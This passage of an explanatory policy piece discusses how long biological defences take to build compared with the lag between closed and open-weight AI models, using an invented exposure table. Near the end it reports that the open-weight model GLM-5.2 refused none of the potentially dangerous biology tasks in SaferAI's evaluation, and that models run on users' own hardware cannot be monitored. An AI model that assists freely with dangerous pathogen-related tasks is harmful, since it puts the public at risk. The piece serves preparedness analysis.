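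Biological defences take longer still. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Governments could write screening rules fairly quickly, but stockpiles require factories, and a universal flu vaccine requires discoveries whose timing nobody can predict. Better AI may speed up the research, but distributing a vaccine would still take much longer than distributing a software update, as Mozilla does.

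An invented example shows how much advance warning helps. Suppose open-weight models gain a dangerous ability five months after the first closed model does. The table gives how long people are exposed before their defence is ready.

| Time the defence takes | Exposure with no warning | Exposure with a year's warning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | none |
| 12 months | 7 months | none |
| 36 months | 31 months | 19 months |

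For the slowest defences, a year of warning helps more than doubling the lag, without any developer having to withhold anything. But governments must spend money on a threat that no model yet poses.

Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of doing so. By mid-2026, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and it refused none of the potentially dangerous tasks. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can monitor a model that runs on its user's own hardware. Preparations that take years will probably come too late for this first wave of models if governments didn't start them in 2025.
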